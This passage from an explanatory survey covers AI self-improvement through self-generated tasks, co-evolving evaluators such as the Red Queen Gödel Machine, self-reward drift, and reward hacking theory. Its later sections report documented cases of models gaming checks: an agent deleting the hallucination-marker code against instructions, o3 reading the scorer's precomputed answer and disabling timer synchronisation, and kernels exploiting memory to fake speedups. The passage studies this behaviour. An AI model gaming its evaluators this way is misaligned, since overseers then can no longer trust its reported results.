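|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Cannot occur | 0.04 |
| 12.5% | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

R-Zero measures the rate as the share of answers that match the most common one, so it is never zero. Absolute Zero's formula gives the highest reward to tasks that are barely solvable. Liu and colleagues tested each of the three rewards in their own system, and the average benchmark score was 40.7% with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 44.9% with their own.

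Tests against a frozen opponent showed that both the Challenger and the Reasoner improved during training. A frozen Reasoner's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as later Challengers asked harder questions. Against a frozen Challenger, later Reasoners raised the success rate from 55% to 85%. The documents also helped, as the model scored 43.9% with them and 40.7% without. They make a false answer less likely, but a question with a true answer can still be ambiguous or badly worded.

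### What happens in longer runs

Gains from self-generated tasks often come early. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to search for information. Its solvers peaked within about 50 steps, and later rounds added little or nothing.

One reason is that the tasks stop being new. R-Zero's penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch, so a problem about two trains can return as the same problem about two boats. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that questions that look different can require the same reasoning, and that a system can return to old kinds of question in later rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's questions stopped becoming more varied early in training, and that standard measures of wording did not detect this.

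Tasks can also be new and learnable without being useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A second model wrote practice problems. When it wrote them without seeing the unsolved statements, many of the problems were of suitable difficulty, but the first model proved no more of the 3,323 statements after training on them than it did after ordinary training.

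Showing the system an unsolved statement each time helped, but over a long run the practice problems degenerated. More than 80% ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original statements, and the conclusions grew nearly ten times as long. Bailey and colleagues therefore added a Guide, a model that scores each practice problem for relevance and clarity. The problems then stayed close to the originals in length and form. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the statements with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference given an uncertainty of about 1.1 points.

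After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter system had solved more of the statements than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The comparison gives the smaller model an advantage because it had made over six million attempts at these statements and the practice problems.

### Models as judges of what is interesting

An agent in a kitchen could keep learning slightly different ways to arrange the cutlery indefinitely. Each arrangement is new and learnable, but few people would think it worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that formulas for novelty keep failing in this way. It instead uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, because the model was trained on a large amount of text about what people find interesting or boring.

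The OMNI paper tests its method of choosing tasks in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The available tasks were 15 varied ones, 90 repetitive ones such as "collect seven pieces of wood", and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. OMNI favours tasks on which the agent is making progress, then divides the chance of choosing a task by 1,000 if GPT-3 labels it boring.

| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned, of 105 possible | Varied tasks learned, of 15 |
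|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 |

An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time. OMNI learned more of both the interesting and the boring tasks, probably because training on varied tasks builds skills that the boring ones also need. GPT-3 did nearly as well as a judge given the researchers' list of 15 interesting tasks. This shows that GPT-3's judgments of what was interesting were close to the researchers', though the boring tasks were easy to spot in this case.

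*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) writes each new task as a program instead of choosing from a fixed list. The program contains a simulated world, a reward and a rule for when the task ends. One model proposes a task after seeing similar ones from an archive, and a second check rejects the proposal if it adds nothing interesting to those tasks. A simulated robot then tries to learn the task. The archive also includes tasks the robot failed to learn, so that later proposals can take them into account. In principle, code can describe any task that a computer can simulate, but the experiments used one physics simulator and a robot with six possible actions.

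One objection is that the system can explore only the tasks that the judge accepts. A model trained on human writing may reject a kind of task that nobody has written about, even if attempting it would have led to something useful. Novelty search was motivated by a similar problem with deceptive objectives, which can reject the intermediate steps that lead to a solution. Comparing each proposal with the archive prevents repetition, but it doesn't change the judge's criteria.

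Bailey and colleagues see a similar limit in their own system, whose Guide never learns. They think a fixed Guide is probably not enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change. They suggest training the Guide on results, for example by rewarding it for approving practice problems that soon led to a proof. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge together with the task writer and the solver.

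Results are harder to get in areas where nobody can check the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a success rate means little there, so the system can't tell how difficult its own tasks are. It also warns that models tend to propose tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as tasks that depend on a subtle metaphor.

### Broad goals compared with benchmarks

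The agents in *RSI-Env* decide for themselves what to improve. Each starts as a 27-billion-parameter model with a minimal scaffold. It has ten rounds of up to three hours, in which it can rewrite the scaffold, train the model or do both. After each accepted change, the new version takes over the research. The environment accepts any version that runs, even if it is no better, so an agent with only a broad goal has to invent its own tests to find out whether a change helped.

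The changes in score, in percentage points, show how unevenly the broad goals worked:

| Goal | GPQA Diamond: science | AIME: mathematics | Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | SimpleQA: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve in general | +8.0 | +3.3 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning | +4.0 | 0.0 | −5.7 | −2.0 |
| Using tools | +5.0 | +16.7 | +2.2 | −2.0 |
| Knowledge | −12.2 | +13.4 | −6.8 | +6.0 |

Every agent improved on at least one test related to its goal but got worse on something else, despite instructions to preserve its other abilities. The knowledge agent raised its SimpleQA score from 82% to 85% by changing its scaffold, and the new version then wrote 48 training examples that raised the score to 88%.

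Some of the differences are too small to mean much. The 2.2-point gain on Terminal-Bench is two tasks out of 89, and the results come from single runs.

Benchmark feedback led to better results than the broad goals on the AIME and Terminal-Bench, but on SimpleQA the agent finished more than 16 points below its starting score. A drop that large on 500 questions is unlikely to be chance, though the experiment does not establish the cause. The environment doesn't use scores to decide which versions to keep, so an agent can carry a harmful change forward to the end.

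Stronger outside models were not reliably better at improving agents than the agents themselves. When GPT-5.6 Sol made the changes under the broad goals, it stopped after just over an hour of the 30 available, while the self-improving agents used 25 to 29 hours. Under the knowledge goal, it raised the agent's SimpleQA score to 86.6%, slightly below the score the agent reached by improving itself.

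### Measuring whether novelty continues

POET's count works only for systems that pair tasks with solvers. Artificial life researchers had an earlier and more general method. In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and their colleagues developed evolutionary activity statistics, which measure how long the components of an evolving system persist. A component can be a gene, a species or a piece of code. In the simplest version, its activity goes up by one in each time step in which it exists, and

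total activity = sum of the activity of all components present

new activity = activity of components that have just passed a threshold / number of components

The threshold separates components that persist because they are useful from those that persist by chance. To set it, researchers run a copy of the system with the same births and deaths but with survivors chosen at random. If no gene in the random copy lasts longer than 40 generations, a gene that does so in the real system has probably survived because it helps. Evolution is still producing useful novelty as long as genes keep passing the threshold, but has stopped doing so if none pass, even if mutation keeps creating new genes.

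By this test, activity kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds that Bedau and colleagues examined. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a simulated world of competing creatures, passed the test. The result can depend on what researchers count as a component, and a gene that persists doesn't necessarily make the creature carrying it more capable.

Even a huge supply of tasks can stop offering anything new, as DeepMind's agent AdA shows. It trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with about 25 billion possible tasks, and the system automatically chose those near the edge of its ability. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA's novelty levelled off after about a month of training. The tasks combine the same kinds of objects, rules and landscapes, so an agent that has learned how to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game may find little new in further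 combinations. The task space therefore probably set the limit, as it did for the original POET, although the fixed size of the neural network could also have stopped AdA from improving.

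## Evaluators that change along with the agent

A system that invents its own tasks still depends on the evaluator that grades its answers. In one experiment with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob and colleagues had an agent write research papers while a second, fixed agent decided whether to accept them. By the end of the search, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's papers in the validation set, the data used to choose between versions. The writer's score could not increase any further, even if its papers could still improve.

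If the reviewer can be replaced freely, each new one may be more lenient than the last, and the acceptance rate can then rise even if the papers stay the same. In a July 2026 blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues write that this removes the limit a fixed reviewer places on improvement but allows standards to fall indefinitely.

### What happens when models reward themselves

Researchers have seen this drift when models judge their own work. In Meta-Rewarding, a language model answers questions, judges its answers and then judges those judgments. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), the model gradually came to favour high scores when judging its own judgments.

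A simple form of self-reward shows how this can go wrong. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. Training on this reward makes likely answers likelier. For example, if a question has two possible answers, one common training rule would square their probabilities each round and rescale them to add up to 1.

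| Probability of the correct answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model initially prefers it | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Model initially prefers the wrong answer | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The average reward rises equally in both cases, so it can't show whether the model is getting better or worse.

Chen and colleagues call the general pattern a self-confirming loop. A model that judges its own work tends to miss its own errors. They cite an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount that changed from one round to the next fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round increased it again.

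Self-evaluation can still help over short periods. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026), a model designed teams of agents, ran them, graded the results and then trained on its own records of the work. After two cycles, performance per output token on four open-ended benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high. Two cycles are too few to show whether the model's grading would drift.

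A fixed evaluator can also stay reliable for a while as the agent trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four other models, froze it and used it to train a model for 100 steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout, so the model had not learned to inflate its score.

Longer training gives a model more time to find an evaluator's flaws. A common safeguard penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that this penalty limits drift but doesn't fix a reward that is out of date or easy to exploit.

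### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its evaluator fixed for a period called an epoch, and changes it only if a challenger does better on labelled data. Each entry in its archive is a workspace containing the code for the evaluators, the agents that do the tasks, and a meta-agent that edits all of this code, including its own. The meta-agent can't edit the software that runs the search and records the scores.

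1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores every task agent until the next checkpoint.
2. The meta-agent edits workspaces to create new ones. The system chooses parents by their descendants' results, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Some edits produce new evaluators, which become challengers.
3. At the checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator and the challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, these are papers that people accepted or rejected.
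4. The evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy takes over. If there is a tie, the current one stays.
5. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and recalculates the rankings. It keeps the agents and any scores that came from other sources, such as software tests.

The cautious estimate protects against challengers that were merely lucky:

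estimate = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + correct, 1 + incorrect)

The Beta distribution describes which accuracies are plausible given the results so far. An evaluator that judged nine of ten examples correctly gets an estimate of 0.64, while one that judged 80 of 100 correctly gets 0.73. The second would rank higher despite its lower raw accuracy because it was tested on more examples.

Erasing old scores when an evaluator is replaced matters because "accept" may mean something different under the new evaluator. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely changed after an evaluator was replaced (rank correlation of at least 0.90). Outdated scores accumulated, the system stopped replacing evaluators, and the search kept returning to the same agents.

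### Why re-scoring stays affordable

When the system replaces its evaluator, the new one has to rescore old agents before the system can compare them with new ones. If the system could replace its evaluator after every test, the amount of rescoring would grow with the square of the number of tests. It can therefore replace the evaluator only at checkpoints, which come after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on.

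At a checkpoint after c tests, there are at most c old scores to redo. The main runs outside DeepSWE had a budget of 12,288 tests, so the last checkpoint came after 8,192:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383

With a possible replacement after every test, the total could have reached about 75 million. In general, if each checkpoint comes ρ times as far into the search as the last and the budget is B, then

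total re-scoring ≤ ρB / (ρ − 1)

With doubling, this is at most twice the budget, however long the search runs. The actual total is lower because the system re-scores an old agent only when the search returns to it, and it reuses the agent's saved work. The spacing also gives later evaluators more influence, with the one in place after test 8,192 guiding the last third of the search.

### Results in coding

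In the coding experiments, software tests scored the coder while a second agent reviewed its changes. Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a search that had the same kind of editable meta-agent but kept its evaluators fixed. They set aside 28 of the 113 long programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark for the final test. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort for the coder.

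| Reasoning effort in the final test | GPT-6 Astra with a standard scaffold | Fixed-evaluator search | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the two searches differed by two tasks (23 against 21), based on one run of each. On Polyglot they differed by three tasks out of 166 (71.7% against 69.9%), though the Red Queen search also used fewer tokens.

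The reviewer's judgments probably did not produce the gain on DeepSWE. The system replaced its reviewer 11 times, and every reviewer before the last approved nearly everything, including 82% to 100% of the faulty changes. The winning coder appeared after three replacements, when the reviews contained almost no information about whether the code worked.

Another possible explanation is that the coder and the reviewer share code. In this run, 83% of the accepted code edits affected code or infrastructure that both used, so work on one could improve the other. A difference of two tasks could also be due to chance.

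The last reviewer was better than an earlier one at telling correct changes from faulty ones, but it was also much stricter. On the 337 changes that both judged, it approved 19% of the faulty ones and 47% of the correct ones, compared with 85% and 89% for the earlier reviewer.

### A changing task for a robot

The same framework allows the tasks to change without changing the evaluator's basic rule. In one experiment, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. One version of the search used the same walking task throughout, while the other added an obstacle after 20 tests and a wider one after 50. The researchers then asked the best agents to write rewards for jumping, which had not been part of the search.

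| | Fixed task | Obstacles added |
|---|---|---|
| Average height reached by the robot's torso | 0.306 m | 0.365 m |
| Searches that produced a jump | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

This experiment is some evidence that changing the objective can help agents generalise. The researchers designed the obstacles and chose when to add them, so it doesn't show that a system can find a useful sequence of obstacles by itself.

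### Paper writing and lenient reviewers

The largest gains came in paper writing, where no software test can grade the result. Each writer received the title and abstract of an existing paper and had to write a full paper from them. Four automated reviewers then judged 100 papers by each writer.

| Share of papers accepted | Writer from fixed-evaluator search | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, five times the cost |
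|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from Sakana AI | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Reviewer from *Hyperagents* | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen's own strict reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The result holds when the system's own reviewer is excluded, with averages of 25.7%, 42.0% and 43.7%. But no human expert read the papers, and the reviewers' standards differ so much that one accepted 5% of a writer's papers and another accepted 86%. The writer also had no experiments of its own to report, so acceptance may reflect how convincing a paper is rather than whether its findings are true.

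Automated reviewers also accepted machine-written papers too readily. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human papers. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the Red Queen writers.

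Equal acceptance rates may still be unfair, because a good reviewer would accept fewer machine-written papers if they were worse than the human ones. Nobody has measured how good the machine-written papers were.

### Narrow results in proof writing

For mathematical proofs, the anchor was a set of human grades for solutions to Olympiad problems. In the test, the provers attempted 20 held-out problems, and three automated graders gave each proof up to seven points.

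| Prover | Average score | Proofs given full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built pipeline | 4.07 | 55.0% |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 3.73 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, shorter search | 3.73 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, longer search | 4.33 | 48.3% |

The shorter Red Queen search did no better than the fixed-evaluator one. The longer search produced the highest average score, but its lead over the hand-built pipeline was smaller than the standard error of either score, and fewer of its proofs earned full marks.

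One of the three graders had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover. It gave that prover's proofs about 4.9 points on average, while the other two gave them 4.03 and gave the hand-built pipeline's proofs 4.08. The prover's lead therefore comes entirely from the grader it evolved with. That grader may recognise merits the others miss, or the prover may have learned to suit it.

A separate experiment tested which parts of the method mattered for grading. The full system's grader agreed exactly with human grades 67.3% of the time. A control that let the graders' code evolve but used the same grader to guide the search throughout reached 65.7%. Replacing graders without training them against previously accepted proofs gave 58.8%. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't establish that replacing the evaluator produces better graders.

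### Revising the reward during training

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training a model's weights for creative writing and roleplay, where a judge model scores answers against written criteria. As in ArenaRL, the scores of later answers bunched together. Changing the criteria doesn't always help. If an answer contains invented statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may lower its average score only slightly, while a separate penalty can lower it a lot.

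The system can therefore change its criteria, how it scores answers and how it combines the scores. Every five training steps, a designer agent examines recent answers and their rewards, looks for a specific failure and proposes several repairs. The system then scores the same saved answers with the current reward and with each proposed repair. It adopts a repair only if the repair fixes the failure without disturbing rewards that already worked.

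| Model or reward | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Whole reward system changes | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final reward system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

The last row shows that the reward system that emerged at the end of training did much worse in roleplay when the researchers used it from the beginning. The benefit came from changing the reward as the model changed, rather than from finding one better reward. The gains in writing were small, and three other language models gave the final scores.

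### Testing the checks before using them

*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds a new evaluator for each office task. Suppose an agent's weekly report gives a completion rate of 92%, but the source data give 78%. A judge that looks only at the presentation might miss this. Reward Engine writes a check that recalculates the rate and records the evidence for its verdict.

Because the check could be wrong, the system first tests it on examples that should pass, examples with a deliberate error, and near misses. It accepts a repair to the check only if the repair fixes at least one failure and preserves every earlier correct verdict. The checks stay fixed while the agent revises its work and can change only between rounds, while the agent's weights never change.

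On 104 tasks from Claw-Eval, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the average score rose by 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.2). On 50 office tasks, it rose by 1.2 points (−1.6 to 4.0). The share of office tasks completed in all three runs increased from 45% to 54%. Feng and colleagues did not compare methods using the same amount of compute, although theirs makes many more model calls than a single attempt.

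The three systems differ most in what keeps a revised evaluator honest:

| System | When the evaluator can change | What a revision must do |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | At increasingly distant checkpoints | Score higher on labelled examples |
| EvoRS | Every five training steps | Fix a failure in the model's recent answers |
| Reward Engine | Between rounds of work | Fix a failed check without losing earlier correct verdicts |

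Reward Engine uses language models to give its "correct" verdicts, and Feng and colleagues did not measure their accuracy. Wrong labels are therefore as permanent as right ones. EvoRS also relies on a model to decide what counts as a failure. The Red Queen Gödel Machine has the most reliable reference, but that reference also limits it.

### How labelled data limit the evaluator

Iacob and colleagues concede that the anchor limits what their evaluators can learn. The evaluators can drift if the anchor is poor, and even a good anchor keeps them accurate only by the standards already in its labels. If an evaluator rejected a paper for a serious flaw, but human reviewers had accepted that paper, the rejection would count as a mistake.

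The number of times the evaluator can be replaced is also limited because its score has a maximum, just as an agent can set only so many new records on a fixed test. With N equally weighted examples and an exact comparison, there can be at most N replacements. After that, the agents face a fixed evaluator again.

Their proposed way past this is to add other objectives and use the anchor mainly as a guardrail. The strict paper reviewer is their first example. Its objective combined three shares:

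objective = ½ × good papers accepted + ¼ × poor papers rejected + ¼ × previously accepted machine papers rejected

"Good" and "poor" refer to the human decisions. A hypothetical reviewer that correctly judges 84% of both good and poor papers and rejects 20% of the machine papers scores 0.68. A second reviewer that correctly judges only 80% of each but rejects 70% of the machine papers scores 0.775, so the system ranks it higher.

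In the real change, accuracy on human papers similarly fell from 84% to 80%, a difference of four papers in the test set. The July post said the reviewer's accuracy stayed roughly the same, but the current paper acknowledges that the extra objective lowers accuracy by design.

This method can correct a known bias, but it doesn't show that an evaluator can discover better standards by itself. The new information came from the researchers, who had already noticed the leniency and decided that the machine papers should count as papers to reject.

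On DeepSWE, the system rewarded new reviewers for rejecting changes that their predecessors had accepted, which may have been the wrong decision for code. One predecessor had accepted about 162 changes that passed the tests and 23 that failed. Rewarding a successor for rejecting all of these would mostly teach it to reject correct code, which may help explain why the final reviewer was so harsh.

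Adding objectives also makes progress harder to measure. The collection of previously accepted work changes after each replacement, so a higher combined score may reflect an easier collection rather than a better evaluator. Only the anchor's part of the score remains comparable.

### The hierarchy of verification

Chen and colleagues' survey places these difficulties in a wider pattern. It ranks evaluators by how far their verdicts can be trusted:

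| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks every step of a proof | Covers relatively few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Software tests | Wrong programs can pass |
| Learned judge | A language model that reviews papers | Limited by its own ability and open to gaming |
| Intrinsic signal | A model's confidence in its answer | The easiest to game |

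The survey finds that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use evaluators near the top of this hierarchy, and concludes that self-improvement is "only as real as its verification". Chen and colleagues present the pattern as a qualitative observation, not a measured law. It may arise partly because improvement is easier to demonstrate where researchers can check it.

The Red Queen results fit the pattern. The system led by two or three tasks when software tests scored its work. Its papers' acceptance rate nearly doubled under learned judges, but it is also hardest to tell whether the work improved when those judges score it. An anchor makes a learned judge more like execution feedback on examples similar to the labelled data, but offers less assurance about new kinds of work.

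Chen and colleagues consider it unresolved whether evaluators that evolve with their agents can escape the self-confirming loop or only add another layer to it. They cite A-Evolve-Training as one encouraging case. This system ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human intervention. Its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on an external measure stayed the same. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It could do so because it had an external result for comparison. Labelled data serve the same purpose in the Red Queen Gödel Machine.

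The hierarchy also takes the goal as given. Even a perfectly reliable evaluator can keep a system working on a question that is no longer worth answering, and Chen and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether a system would recognize this.

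## How open-ended objectives are gamed and how gaming is limited

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without the improvement the score was meant to measure. Even software tests, which rank near the top of Chen and colleagues' hierarchy, can have flaws that a system learns to exploit. The damage depends partly on the scoring scale. Exploiting a flaw in one pass/fail test gains at most one pass, but exploiting a flaw in a score with no maximum can add more to the score than all the real improvements combined.

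### One faulty timer among ten tasks

Suppose two agents each try to speed up ten programs. The honest agent makes all ten three times as fast. The cheating agent leaves nine unchanged and tampers with the timer for the tenth so that it shows a 100,000-fold speedup.

| Average over ten tasks | Honest agent | Cheating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs at least twice as fast | 100% | 10% |
| Speedup | 3 | 10,001 |
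| Doublings of speed (log₂ of the speedup) | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Doublings, at most 3 per task | 1.58 | 0.30 |

Taking the logarithm removes nearly all of the cheating agent's false lead, but the agent still wins. If the timer reported zero seconds, even the logarithm would be infinite.

KernelBench scores the kernels that agents write for graphics chips by how much faster they run than a reference program. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told an agent to look for ways to cheat. The agent found the reference program in memory and made it do useless multiplications before each timed run. The benchmark reported a speedup of 93,862 times.

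All KernelBench tasks use the same timing code, so one trick can work on all of them. A shared flaw could also produce a perfect score on a pass/fail benchmark, but the false gain would stop at 100%.

In a self-improvement loop, the harm can last beyond the round in which it occurs. If the loop always builds on the agent with the highest score, every later agent descends from the one that cheated. A later edit that makes the nine neglected programs 10% faster would raise the average score of 10,001 by only 0.09.

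### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy is safe. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies, π and π′, in the opposite order to the true reward:

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

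If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must make a definite choice about each room, because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen.

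That guarantee fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten. The proxy scores the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, but the first is worth 1 to the owner and the second is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, if the agent can use any policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. The same is true when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists, but their method for constructing one requires the true reward, which designers usually don't have.

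The theorem applies whether or not the designer caps the score, so a cap can limit the damage from hacking but can't make a proxy unhackable. It proves only that a harmful trade exists, not that a search will find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) gives a later definition, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable only if optimising it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

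### How far to push an imperfect proxy

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the large model. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. Their formulas for the true gain were

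choosing the best of n answers: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's flaws offset that gain.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain peaks at 1 when choosing the best of about 150 answers and falls to 0.75 when choosing the best of 22,000. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

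In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at any given KL divergence from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and the models date from the GPT-3 era.

They found no simple formula for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one:

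true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of human comparisons, σ the spread in the true quality of answers, and p the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, and a million allow at most 4.5σ. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and may do harm.

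Quality in this model follows a bell curve and has no maximum, but the evaluator's limited information imposes a limit. This limit grows slowly, for much the same reason as in Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of slot machines. Aouad and colleagues assume that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about another's, which is unrealistic. Still, the predicted pattern fitted their experiments closely, with R² between 97% and 99%, although the experiments again used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people.

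### Rare errors of enormous size

A faulty timer differs from an ordinary measurement error because it is rare and huge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what such errors do. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy as

proxy = true value + error

A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. When the proxy is heavy-tailed, a model can provably raise its average proxy score without limit while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. If the true value is light-tailed, it may not improve at all.

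Suppose the chance that an answer's score contains an error above t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. If a model changes only so that 1% of its answers have errors this large, its average score rises by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 from the original model. If instead 0.001% of its answers have errors above a million, the average also rises by more than 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. A penalty on divergence would therefore be very small in both cases.

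The outlook is much better with light-tailed errors. If such an error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. For example, when the true value and the error follow bell curves of equal width, answers that score 10 points above the mean have a true value 5 points above the mean on average.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found results broadly consistent with light tails. Their automated search for high-scoring nonsense found only text with modest scores. But they doubt that errors are independent of true value. Learned reward models are also only one kind of evaluator, and extreme errors are more likely when an evaluator measures speedup with a timer that the agent can alter.

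### Documented cases

Hacking also happens on bounded scales. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on the problem of fabricated tool use, in which the language model would write out a test command and a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. The system scored agents from 0 to 2. It added hidden markers to the record of each real tool call, and a marker in the model's own text meant that the model had made up the call.

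One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits. Against instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the check found none. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. Because scores were capped at 2.0, the cheating agent led by only 0.33, but it still ranked first.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid some correctness checks, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes kernels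 that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark.

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common trick that exploits reused memory. The evaluator runs the reference program, which leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory. A kernel that does nothing may then receive the same memory for its output, so the evaluator reads the correct answer there.

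METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast kernel, o3 searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish.

The model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. This may be because RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring function, but its tasks were also harder and used different scaffolding. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered no all ten times. Telling it not to cheat had almost no effect.

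### Newer rates

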